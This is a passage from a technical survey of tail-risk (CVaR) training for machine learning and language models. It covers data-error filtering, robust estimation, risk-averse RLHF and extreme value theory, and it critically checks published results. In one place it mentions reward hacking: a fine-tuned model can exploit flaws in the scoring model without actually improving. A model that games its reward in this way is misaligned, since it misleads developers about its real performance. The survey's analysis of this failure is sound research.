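A fraction of faulty examples small enough to barely affect training on the average loss can dominate training at a small α, because those examples can make up much of the tail. Their share of the tail is lower if some of them have ordinary losses. But it tends to rise during training, because the model learns the valid hard examples, which then leave the tail, while the faulty ones remain.

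In language-model training, the effect depends on the kind of fault:

- A prompt with no correct answer always has a reward of 0, so it stays in the tail permanently. Under GRPO it provides no training signal and only wastes computation.
- A question with a wrong reference answer is worse, because the model earns a reward for repeating the mistake.
- A reward model that scores a good response far too low puts it in the tail and teaches the policy to avoid it. If the score is far too high, a bad response may leave the tail, and training no longer corrects it.

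*DORO* demonstrates the problem on COMPAS. On the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR training gave lower accuracy than training on the average loss, overall and for the worst of four demographic groups. Its accuracy also jumped up and down during training, even though the CVaR loss fell steadily on training and test data.

The researchers then removed 1,000 examples in five rounds, each time training a model on the average loss and removing the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining data, CVaR training was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, CVaR training deteriorated badly, while training on the average loss was only slightly affected.

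The label-flipping test is the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew those labels were wrong. Removing the highest-loss examples also removes valid hard cases, so the improvement cannot be due to fewer errors alone.

### Ignoring the worst of the tail

The method proposed in *DORO* drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and computes CVaR on the rest. For the ten prompts from the first section, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it drops the example with a loss of 16. The tail then consists of the 8 and most of the next loss, 4, which gives a CVaR of 6.2 instead of 12. This is an improvement if the 16 is a labelling error, but if it is a real failure, training ignores the model's worst result.

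The number of examples to remove is rounded down, so at ε = 0.005 the filter does nothing in batches of fewer than 200.

The researchers tested the filter on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Average training | CVaR | CVaR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
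| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Plain CVaR training raised worst-group accuracy only on CelebA, where it also reduced average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. The filter raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. The 95% confidence intervals on CelebA and CivilComments are about ±2 to ±4 points, and those for the two CVaR methods overlap on CivilComments. Average accuracy on CivilComments was 92.0% with training on the average loss, 89.1% with CVaR and 90.5% with the filter. The researchers chose the best α and ε for each method by worst-group accuracy, which favors the filtered version because it has one more setting to tune.

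Filtering also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points with CVaR, 4.0 with the filter, and 0.7 with training on the average loss.

On CelebA, the filtered method did best at α = 0.25. This is much larger than the α = 0.008 that the guarantee from the first section would require, since the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. One likely reason is the share of errors in the tail. The researchers conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is faulty, because the filter worked best at ε = 0.005. Errors could then make up more than 60% of an unfiltered tail at α = 0.008, but at most 2% at α = 0.25. The noise of small tails within each batch, described in the previous section, also favors a larger α.

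*DORO* proves that a model that exactly minimises its filtered objective has close to the lowest possible CVaR on clean data. But the algorithm for neural networks is not guaranteed to find that model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) makes this criticism and shows that the algorithm can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data, because its filter is only a heuristic. The filter relies on the current model's losses, and a model that has begun to fit the faulty examples may give them lower losses than valid ones.

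### Robust estimates of CVaR

A single faulty loss can change CVaR much more than the mean. If an eleventh prompt with a faulty loss of 20 is added to the ten prompts, at α = 0.2, VaR rises from 4 to 8 and CVaR from 12 to 17.1, while the mean rises only from 4 to 5.5. VaR, the tail threshold, jumps because no losses lie between 4 and 8. Mulumudi and colleagues prove more generally that if very few losses lie near the threshold, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can move it by a large amount, however much data there is.

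They also analyse how accurately one can estimate CVaR when a fraction ε of the data is corrupted and the valid losses have heavy tails. If the valid losses have finite variance, their error bound contains a term proportional to √ε/α, which more data does not reduce. If α is ten times smaller, the corrupted fraction must be a hundred times smaller to keep this term the same.

Their estimator achieves this bound by combining two standard ideas. It caps extreme losses, then takes the median of estimates of the objective computed on separate blocks of the data. With 5 corrupted examples and 20 blocks, for instance, at least 15 blocks are clean, so the corrupted ones cannot move the median very far. The analysis assumes that the corruption does not depend on the sample. Mulumudi and colleagues note that the method isn't directly practical for models with many parameters, because it must compare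 a very large number of candidates.

A less ambitious approach is to use a robust estimate only to choose between models. In *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, Holland and Haress (2020) run several ordinary training processes in parallel and select the result with the lowest robust estimate of CVaR. To compute the estimate, they find the threshold on one half of a sample. On the other half, they set losses below the threshold to zero, take a robust mean such as the median of block means, and divide by α. The method needs only finite variance and a loss distribution that is neither too steep nor too flat near the threshold. The error bound again grows as 1/α.

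Robust methods of this kind limit the influence of extreme losses whether or not they result from errors in the data. A developer needs information other than the loss, such as a second check of the label, to tell a wrong label from a rare but real failure. Averaging losses within topics before taking the tail, as Oren and colleagues did, also reduces the influence of isolated errors.

### Training on high-loss tokens

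*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reports gains from training language models on the tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest losses, without filtering out errors. These gains don't necessarily contradict the results above, because by default the method skips only the 10% of tokens with the lowest losses in each batch. Its default α of 0.1 is a confidence level, so the tail fraction is 0.9.

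With a tail this broad, no token's weight grows by more than a factor of 1.11. If 1% of tokens are faulty, they make up at most 1.1% of the tail. The method also has a different main purpose, which is to save computation by not calculating gradients for tokens the model already predicts well.

Bal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 to 774 million parameters. Their method reached a lower validation loss than training on the average loss, using 5.85% less computation on average. With equal computation, the smallest model averaged 39.1% accuracy on nine benchmarks with their method and 38.4% with training on the average loss. About half of this difference came from one benchmark with a standard error of almost 5 points, and training on the average loss did better by 1 point on another.

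They also tried tail fractions from 0.5 to 0.95 and found the best balance between computation and quality at 0.8 to 0.9. These results measure average performance, so they do not show whether the method improves the worst cases. They are also weak evidence about tail fractions of 0.1 or less. RiskPO's objective also uses a broad tail, with eight ninths of its weight on CVaR at α = 0.8.

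## Language models fine-tuned at different tail fractions

RiskPO and ESLM put most of their weight on tails that contain at least 80% of cases. Other researchers have fine-tuned language models on tails as narrow as α = 0.1, mostly to make toxic or harmful responses rarer.

The fine-tuning methods in this section start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. They then have people choose between pairs of the model's responses and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score minus a penalty, usually the KL divergence, that keeps the language model close to the version from the first step.

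### Risk-averse RLHF

Ordinary RLHF maximises the mean score, so very good responses can make up for harmful ones. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) changes the last step of RLHF to train on the worst responses. In each iteration, the algorithm generates a response to each prompt in a batch, keeps the responses with the lowest returns, and runs an ordinary RLHF update on those alone.

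The number it keeps shrinks during training:

1. For an initial period, it keeps the whole batch.
2. It then drops responses at a constant rate until only a fraction α of the batch remains.
3. It keeps that fraction until training ends.

A run might have 1,000 iterations, a batch of 100 responses and a target of α = 0.2. If the first period lasts 100 iterations and the second ends at iteration 900, the algorithm trains on 60 responses at iteration 500 and on 20 from iteration 900 onwards.

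The schedule comes from Greenberg and colleagues, whose maze agent failed when it used a schedule without also practising under harder conditions. Chaudhary and colleagues adopted only the schedule. Their starting model should partly make up for the missing practice, because it was first fine-tuned only on positive or non-toxic text. It can therefore produce good responses from the beginning and learn from them in the early full batches.

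The algorithm ranks all responses in the batch together, so its tail is defined at the pair level. This ranking suits Chaudhary and colleagues' aim of focusing training on hazardous prompts. Liu and colleagues, however, write the same method's objective at the response level.

The pooled and response-level objectives can lead to quite different training. Suppose half the prompts are toxic, and every response to them scores below every response to a harmless prompt. At α = 0.2, the pooled objective would train only on responses to toxic prompts, while the response-level objective would train on the worst fifth of responses to every prompt.

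Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model continued a film review from IMDB and had to make it positive. In the other two, it continued passages from Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts, two collections of text with varying toxicity, and had to avoid toxic language. Existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity scored the results.

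In the reported experiments, risk-averse RLHF did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, not just the worst ones. The plots for GPT-2 on IMDB and Jigsaw show the largest advantage on the most negative or toxic prompts.

A higher mean score is compatible with the guarantee that exact tail training cannot improve the mean. The guarantee applies to the quantity the model trains on, which includes the penalty, while the comparison uses only the classifier's score. A tail-trained model could therefore reach a higher mean score by moving further from the original model. Imperfect optimisation could also explain the result, particularly if tail and average gradients mostly agree.

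A high score also doesn't guarantee a good response. One IMDB prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The continuation from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50 and the one from risk-averse RLHF scored +0.69. The higher-scoring one says the acting "was fantastic and I loved", which the sentiment classifier rewards but which makes no sense in that review.

### One model that takes α as an input

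Risk-averse RLHF needs a separate training run for each α. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model that receives α along with the prompt, so a developer can change α after training.

Each training step uses eight prompts and assigns each one an α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 at random. The model generates 32 responses per prompt, and a small second network predicts t, the threshold at the edge of the lowest fraction α of returns for that prompt. The main part of the training signal for a response with return R is the reward version of the threshold formula:

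t − (t − R)₊ / α

As with TFFT's substitute reward, each point below the threshold carries a penalty of 1/α. All responses above the threshold get the same signal, so training doesn't reward making an acceptable response excellent. Unlike risk-averse RLHF, the method also trains on responses outside the tail, so it can move probability towards them.

The original model's weights stay fixed. Training adds five small sets of changes to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and another network sets how much of each to apply based on α. On Pythia-70M, this increased the parameter count by 1% and the training time by 8%. Stating α in the prompt instead gave worse control, even when the model had been trained with such prompts.

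Liu and colleagues tested the model at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which it had seen in training. It almost matched separate risk-averse RLHF models trained at those values. It was at most 0.04 points behind them on a harmlessness scale where scores were around 9, and at most 0.03 behind on a sentiment scale from 0 to 1.

They also prove a bound on how far the model can fall short at values of α between those in the training set. The shortfall is at most the largest shortfall at the training values plus 2Lh, where h is the gap between neighbouring training values and L is at least the range of possible returns divided by the smallest training α. At the settings they used, h = 0.2 and the smallest α is 0.1, so 2Lh is at least four times that range. The bound is therefore larger than any possible shortfall, and the evidence that the model interpolates well is experimental.

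Combining the outputs of two separately trained models worked less well. For a target α of 0.6, Liu and colleagues averaged the next-word scores of the models trained at 0.5 and 0.7, and the combination did worse on harmlessness than either model alone. They explain this with an example much like this one. Suppose one model gives 98% probability to a cautious response, the other gives 98% to a reckless one, and both give 1% to a balanced response. Averaging their scores equally gives the balanced response only about 5%, whereas a model trained with α as an input can learn to make that response the most likely.

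### Training α against evaluation α

Liu and colleagues also used risk-averse RLHF to train Pythia-70M separately at each of the five tail fractions, which directly shows the effect of α. They used the IMDB and RealToxicityPrompts tasks and a third, Safe-RLHF, where the model must answer questions from 19 categories of harm without being harmful.

For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest 13, 26, 39 or 52 scores for an evaluation α of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, respectively, then averaged the results over prompts. This is response-level CVaR, while the published version of risk-averse RLHF trains on a tail pooled across prompts, so the training and evaluation tails may differ in how they are defined as well as in size.

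Higher scores in the table are better. IMDB scores are the classifier's probability that the review is positive. RealToxicityPrompts scores are the negative of the probability that the text is toxic, and Safe-RLHF scores are the negative of a model's estimate of harm.

| Task | Training α | Evaluation α = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
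| | 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| | 0.3 | 7.01 | 8.72 | 8.90 | 9.12 |
| | 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| | 0.7 | 5.47 | 6.85 | 8.78 | 9.16 |
| | 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| IMDB | untrained | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
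| RealToxicityPrompts | untrained | −0.460 | −0.440 | −0.420 | −0.400 |
| | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.098 | −0.092 | −0.086 |
| | 0.3 | −0.126 | −0.097 | −0.093 | −0.082 |
| | 0.5 | −0.174 | −0.112 | −0.091 | −0.083 |
| | 0.7 | −0.238 | −0.151 | −0.106 | −0.084 |
| | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.191 | −0.121 | −0.094 |

The training α strongly affects the worst fifth of responses. On RealToxicityPrompts, their average toxicity probability was 10.5% after training at α = 0.1 and 29.2% after training at α = 0.9. Over the worst 80% of responses (an evaluation α of 0.8), the two models differed by less than one percentage point.

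Only IMDB shows the expected trade-off. Training at a tail fraction of 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the score on the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered it on the worst four fifths from 0.89 to 0.79. On the other two tasks, the model trained at 0.1 did better than the one trained at 0.9 at every tail fraction used for evaluation.

The IMDB trade-off could easily be noise. IMDB scores varied between the five training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.16. The loss of 0.10 at the evaluation α of 0.8 is less than one standard error, and the gain of 0.37 on the worst fifth is a little over two. Scores on the other tasks varied much less between runs, and the gains on the worst fifth are about 6 standard errors on RealToxicityPrompts and 20 on Safe-RLHF.

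The lack of a visible trade-off on the other tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because evaluating at α = 0.8 leaves out the best fifth of responses to each prompt and so doesn't measure the mean. The comparison includes neither the mean score nor a model trained at α = 1.

On Safe-RLHF, the model trained at 0.1 averages 0.40 points higher than the model trained at 0.9 on the worst four fifths of responses. Their overall means would be equal if the model trained at 0.9 averaged 1.6 points higher than the other on the best fifth. This is plausible, because the table implies that the model trained at 0.9 averages 12.3 on responses between the 60% and 80% marks, while the one trained at 0.1 averages 9.4. Training at 0.1 may therefore have reduced the mean on Safe-RLHF without the table showing it.

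### Varying α while the evaluation stays fixed

Liu and colleagues made a finer comparison using the model that takes α as an input. They varied α and measured the worst fifth of the model's responses at every setting.

| Input α | Safe-RLHF | IMDB | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.42 | 0.65 | −0.106 |
| 0.16 | 8.55 | 0.66 | −0.105 |
| 0.22 | 8.48 | 0.65 | −0.108 |
| 0.26 | 7.85 | 0.63 | −0.113 |
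| 0.34 | 7.12 | 0.58 | −0.123 |
| 0.46 | 6.12 | 0.50 | −0.156 |

Scores are highest when the input α is close to the evaluation α of 0.2, as expected from theory. On Safe-RLHF, the score is 0.13 below the best setting with an input of 0.12, and 1.43 below it with an input of 0.34. For a developer who cares about the worst fifth, training on a slightly narrower tail therefore did little harm, while training on a wider one did a lot. The smallest input was 0.12, so it is unclear whether even narrower tails would also do little harm.

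A second sweep set the input α and the evaluation α to the same value each time. Scores mostly rose with α, from 7.77 at 0.12 to 10.62 at 0.86 on Safe-RLHF. This is weak evidence that the input α controls the model's behavior, because the CVaR of a reward rises with the evaluation α even if the model ignores the input α.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of sets of weight changes, which was normally five. With one set, the network that divides the weight between the sets always gives that set full weight, so α cannot influence the responses. The result is in effect one fixed policy trained on the average of CVaR at the five tail fractions, so this test shows how a compromise between them performs.

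On IMDB, this policy scored 0.60 at an evaluation α of 0.2 and 0.84 at 0.8, both between the scores of the models trained at 0.1 and 0.9. On Safe-RLHF, it scored 7.34 and 8.68, below the model trained at 0.1 in both cases. But it used a different training method from those models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Liu and colleagues found that their method usually beat risk-averse RLHF when both used a single α in training, which makes the weak Safe-RLHF result more surprising.

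### Inconsistencies in the scores

Many of the scores for the separately trained models do not fit the evaluation procedure. The worst 26 responses to a prompt include the worst 13, so two neighbouring scores in a row determine the average of the 13 responses between them. For the IMDB model trained at 0.9, the four successive groups of 13 have these averages:

0.29, 0.69, 1.09, 1.49

The scores are meant to be probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If the worst 39 responses average 0.69, the worst 52 can average at most 0.77, but the table gives 0.89. Even 0.77 would be below the 0.79 of the model trained at 0.1, so the only visible trade-off would disappear.

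Because the responses are in order of score, the group averages must also rise along each row. But for the Safe-RLHF model trained at 0.7, they are 5.5, 8.2, 12.6 and 10.3. In total, 10 of the 15 rows for trained models contain an impossible average or a decrease that rounding can't explain.

If the columns come from separate runs, random variation could explain some of the discrepancies. Otherwise, some of the figures must be wrong. The large gains on the worst fifth are the most credible result, because they appear on all three tasks and the sweep with a fixed evaluation α shows the same pattern. Their exact sizes are uncertain, and the evidence for a trade-off on IMDB is very weak.

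### Larger models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments on Pythia-2.8B, which is 40 times larger than the small model, and repeated the Safe-RLHF task on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The published results look almost the same as those for the small model. With Llama, training at a tail fraction of 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the Safe-RLHF score from 5.68 to 8.59 on the worst fifth of responses and from 8.86 to 9.25 on the worst four fifths.

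The models' scores are too similar to count as independent confirmation. For the models trained at a single α, all 60 Pythia-2.8B scores exceed the corresponding Pythia-70M scores by exactly 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. All 20 Llama scores are 0.11 or 0.12 above those of Pythia-70M. Scores from separate training runs on models of different sizes would normally differ by varying amounts, especially when results also vary between runs.

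The scores before training are also odd. On the worst fifth of responses, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −2.70 on harmlessness and Pythia-70M scored −2.83. One would expect a much larger gap, because the Llama model has over a hundred times as many parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions.

The scores for the models that take α as an input do not follow this pattern. For example, their Safe-RLHF scores at α = 0.8 are 9.19 with Pythia-70M, 9.38 with Pythia-2.8B and 9.44 with Llama. These scores suggest that the method works on larger models, but they do not show how the training α affects a larger model's performance at several evaluation levels.

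### What the scoring models reward

In these experiments, the same model supplied the training reward and scored the test responses, so the results measure how well each method raised that model's scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this setup allows superficial improvements and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring without getting better at the task.

Using the same scoring model for training and evaluation also hides a weakness of tail training. Bad responses that the model overrates can drop out of the training tail. They then drop out of the evaluation tail too, so measured CVaR improves even though those responses are still bad.

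Sample responses from Pythia-2.8B show that a better response can receive a lower score. A user asks how to make a poison to kill their boss. With input α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the responses scored 4.53, 2.75, 1.51 and −2.29. All four open with a refusal or say that the act is illegal. The response at 0.8 then recommends a licensed professional's supervision for any attempt, so its low score is reasonable. But the response at 0.6, a short, plain refusal, scored lower than the one at 0.4, which suggests asking the boss for help. These are single responses to a prompt that the researchers selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

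As a check, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10. On Safe-RLHF, the untrained Pythia-70M never won against the model that takes α as an input. Models trained at exactly the evaluation α won 52–56% of their comparisons with the α-input model, while the best of the five fixed models for each evaluation level won 41–47%.

These ratings support the claims that training made the responses safer and that one adjustable model can replace several fixed ones. They don't check the main table, because they don't include a comparison between a model trained at 0.1 and one trained at 0.9. The judge also used the same safety instructions for the film reviews, although the models had been trained to be positive on that task. Liu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people score a set of responses to each prompt and the evaluation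 averages the lowest scores.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

Some newer methods treat fine-tuning as a game between two policies that respond to the same prompt. Instead of a reward model that gives each response a single score, they use a preference model that compares the two responses directly. A policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred. Existing versions maximise the mean payoff. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the mean with a risk measure such as CVaR.

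In the main version of the method, the tail consists of the opponent's responses. Suppose response A wins with probability 0.6 against every opponent response, while response B wins with probability 0.8 against three quarters of them and never wins against the rest. Both have a mean payoff of 0.6, but at α = 0.25, A's CVaR is 0.6 and B's is 0.

In the game's equilibrium, neither policy can improve by changing its responses. As in TFFT's ideal fine-tuned model, each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor, here exp(w/β), where w is the response's mean or risk-adjusted payoff and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If w is the mean payoff, A and B have the same factor. If w is the CVaR at α = 0.25, with β = 0.1, A's factor is about 400 times B's, provided the opponent's responses stay the same. The policy therefore moves strongly towards responses that do reasonably well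 against every rival.

This tail differs from those in the RLHF experiments because B need not be harmful and the prompt need not be hard. B might be a response that some people like and others strongly dislike, or a decent one that is clearly worse than a few excellent alternatives. The α in a preference game is therefore not directly comparable with the α in the tables above.

The framework also allows risk measures over prompts, sampled responses, or groups such as annotators. Horwitz and colleagues note that risk over prompts leaves the equilibrium for each prompt unchanged and affects only how training reaches it. In their theory, the policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently, so giving one prompt more weight does not harm performance on the others. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so these tradeoffs can occur.

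The original game is constant-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single model can train against itself. A risk measure usually destroys that property. In their main theoretical result, Horwitz and colleagues prove that translation invariance, one of the coherence properties that CVaR satisfies, preserves enough of it for self-play to work. Their fast convergence guarantee requires β to be large enough relative to how much the risk measure distorts the preferences, so a developer who wants a more distorting measure may have to keep the model closer to its original version.

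The tail estimate also depends on the number of sampled opponent responses, which Horwitz and colleagues put at tens to low hundreds per step in practice. Samples this small persistently bias the estimates of many risk measures, so Horwitz and colleagues keep a running estimate of the bias and subtract it. In a small numerical test with 15 samples and a different risk measure, this correction reduced the remaining squared error about fiftyfold. CVaR doesn't need the correction when its threshold is learned during training, although sampling noise remains.

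Horwitz and colleagues report that their risk-adjusted models won more safety comparisons, including in harm categories held out from training, with no statistically significant drop in how often judges preferred the models' responses overall. They describe this as robustness "without a performance tax". But a drop can be real without being statistically significant. With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, for example, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a loss of 2 or 3 points would usually go undetected.

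## Failures rarer than the trained tail fraction

For a model trained at α = 0.1, the worst 1 in 1,000 cases make up 1% of the tail, and the worst 1 in a million make up 0.001%. Eliminating a loss of 100 on one case in a million would lower CVaR at 0.1 by only 0.001, so the objective hardly changes when such failures become more or less severe.

Liu and colleagues' language-model experiments used no α below 0.1 in training or 0.2 in evaluation, so they do not show what happens to the worst response in 1,000. Theory limits how bad that response can be, but only loosely.

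### A bound across tail fractions

Suppose that no loss is negative, and let α′ be a tail fraction smaller than α. Then

CVaR at α′ ≤ (α/α′) × CVaR at α

This extends the earlier point that halving α at most doubles CVaR, and the proof is the same. The wider tail contributes α × CVaR at α to the mean loss. The narrower tail lies inside it, so if no losses are negative, its contribution, α′ × CVaR at α′, can't be larger. Dividing by α′ gives the bound. If losses can be negative but have a known minimum, the same argument works after subtracting that minimum from every loss.

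The guarantee weakens a hundredfold as the tail fraction falls from 0.1 to 0.001. A model with a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.1 could have a CVaR of up to 50 at α = 0.001 and up to 50,000 at α = 0.000001. If the loss is a probability of harm, which cannot exceed 1, the bound for this model reaches 1 at α′ = 0.05 and is useless from there down.

No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose model D has a loss of 1 on one prompt in ten, model E has a loss of 100 on one prompt in 1,000, and both have a loss of 0 on every other prompt.

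| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.001 | 1 | 100 |

Average training and tail training at α = 0.1 both treat D and E as equally good, although E's rarest failures are a hundred times worse.

The bound also limits how much training on too wide a tail can worsen CVaR at α′. If training at α finds the exact minimum, the trained model's CVaR at α′ is at most α/α′ times the lowest that any available model achieves. This holds because the trained model has the lowest CVaR at α, and no model's CVaR at α exceeds its CVaR at α′. In the earlier three-model example, where tail training at 0.1 made the rarest prompts worse, the selected model had a CVaR of 22 at 0.01 and the best alternative had 6. The ratio of 3.7 is within the limit of 10.

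### Cases too rare to appear in the data

Lowering the training α helps only if the dataset contains the rare cases. A sample of 100,000 prompts contains on average 0.1 cases of a one-in-a-million failure, and about 90% of such samples contain none. Training at α = 0.000001 would minimise the highest loss in the sample, which is most likely unrelated to the failure.

A developer would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a one-in-a-million failure. Similarly, observing no failures in 100,000 prompts rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 100,000. A service that answers a billion requests a day would fail in this one-in-a-million way about 1,000 times a day.

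Better sampling cannot add rare failures that are missing from a dataset, so a developer has to extrapolate from milder failures or find a way to produce the rare ones.

### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates rare extremes from large but more common values. One of its standard methods, called peaks over threshold, has four steps:

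1. Choose a threshold u that is high enough to be in the tail but that many losses still exceed.
2. Subtract u from each loss above it to get the excesses.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses.
4. Calculate CVaR from the fitted curve, at a tail fraction smaller than the share of losses above u.

Under this distribution, the share of excesses larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. A higher shape ξ means a heavier tail, so large excesses become rare more slowly. At ξ = 0 the curve becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and at ξ = 1 or more CVaR is infinite. A theorem from the 1970s shows that the excesses of a wide range of loss distributions approach this form as the threshold rises, which justifies using it here.

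If p is the share of losses above u, and s = p/α, the fitted curve gives

CVaR at α ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × { 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ }

or u + σ(1 + log s) if ξ = 0.

For example, suppose that 10% of losses exceed 10, by an average of 5. CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 15 whatever the shape of the tail, but the size of rarer losses depends heavily on that shape.

| Shape ξ | Standard deviation of the excesses | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.001 | CVaR at 0.000001 |
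|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| 0.25 | 7.1 | 15 | 58 | 350 |
| 0.4 | 11.2 | 15 | 81 | 1,250 |

All these values are far below the general bound, which is 1,500 at α = 0.001. The fitted curve gives a much more precise estimate because it assumes that the tail continues smoothly, but this assumption also makes the estimate sensitive to errors in ξ. A moderate error changes the estimate by a factor of about two at one in 1,000 and 17 at one in a million.

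### Training on the extrapolated tail

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) used this estimate as a training objective. The algorithm simulates many episodes, fits the tail of the costs and estimates CVaR. It then changes each policy parameter slightly and estimates CVaR again to determine whether the change raises or lowers it.

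One test with a known best policy used 2,000 sampled losses per step and α = 0.002, so empirical CVaR, the plain average of the worst sampled losses, depended on only four losses. The fitted curve used between 40 and 420. It brought the policy parameter closer to the best value in fewer steps, and its advantage was larger for heavier tails. But the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, so the test could not measure the error from fitting the wrong curve.

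A second, more realistic test modeled a financial institution that has sold a stock option and buys shares and other options to protect itself against large price movements. The policy is a single number, the share of one type of risk to offset. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several settings and found the lowest CVaR at α = 0.001 when the policy offset about 60% of the risk. Training used 1,000 or 10,000 paths per step, so empirical CVaR depended on roughly one or ten of them, respectively. Fitting the tail gave much smaller errors in both the policy and the estimated CVaR, especially with 1,000 paths. Neither method converged to the best policy, because both estimates are biased in samples of this size.

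This algorithm needs a separate round of simulations for each parameter, which rules out large neural networks. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) removes this obstacle by fixing the threshold during each training step and calculating the gradient of the fitted CVaR for all parameters at once.

One experiment used a network with four hidden layers of 56 units to hedge an option on a stock that rarely makes large jumps. Two versions of the network differed only in their training objective at α = 0.001, which was either empirical CVaR or CVaR computed from a fitted tail. With the fitted tail, CVaR on validation data fell faster during about the first 15 passes over the data and varied less between four training runs. After about 20 passes, the two versions had nearly equal CVaR.

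Pérez Mendoza and Godin then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme paths, drawn from the 0.1% of paths with the largest option payoffs. The table shows the hedging losses, with gains as negative values.

| | Ordinary paths, empirical CVaR | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, empirical CVaR | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
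| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Highest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail reduced the mean loss on extreme paths by 43%, with no visible worsening on ordinary ones. However, the extreme paths are those with the highest option payouts, which are not necessarily the ones on which a policy loses most. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk, and the two methods' similar validation CVaR supports that caution.

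The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. The fitted tail did better on extreme paths at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. At α = 0.001, empirical CVaR uses only 50 to 400 of these paths. If a shortage of tail data were the main problem, the advantage would probably shrink as the data grew, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin report no clear trend.

### When the fitted tail misleads

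If the threshold u is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that do not follow the tail's shape, but if it is too high, few excesses remain and the estimates of ξ and σ become noisy. Both algorithms try 20 thresholds, test how well the curve fits above each one, and choose a low threshold with an acceptable fit. If no threshold passes, they use empirical CVaR for that step.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing the test does not prove that the curve is right. Their estimate of the shape can also miss a very heavy tail, because they calculate ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses as ½(1 − mean²/variance), which is below ½ for any sample. If the true shape is 0.8, as in one of Davar and colleagues' simulations, the estimate will be too low and will tend to understate the far tail. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also raise negative estimates of ξ to zero, which can overestimate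 risk when losses have a natural upper limit.

The most serious errors occur when the rarest failures have a different cause from the milder ones. In the example above with ξ = 0, the fitted CVaR at α = 0.001 is 38. Suppose a separate fault causes a loss of 1,000 in one case in 10,000. These cases make up a tenth of the tail at 0.001, so the true CVaR is at least 100. But 82% of samples of 2,000 losses contain no such case, and the curve may fit those samples perfectly.

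### Forecasting the worst prompts in deployment

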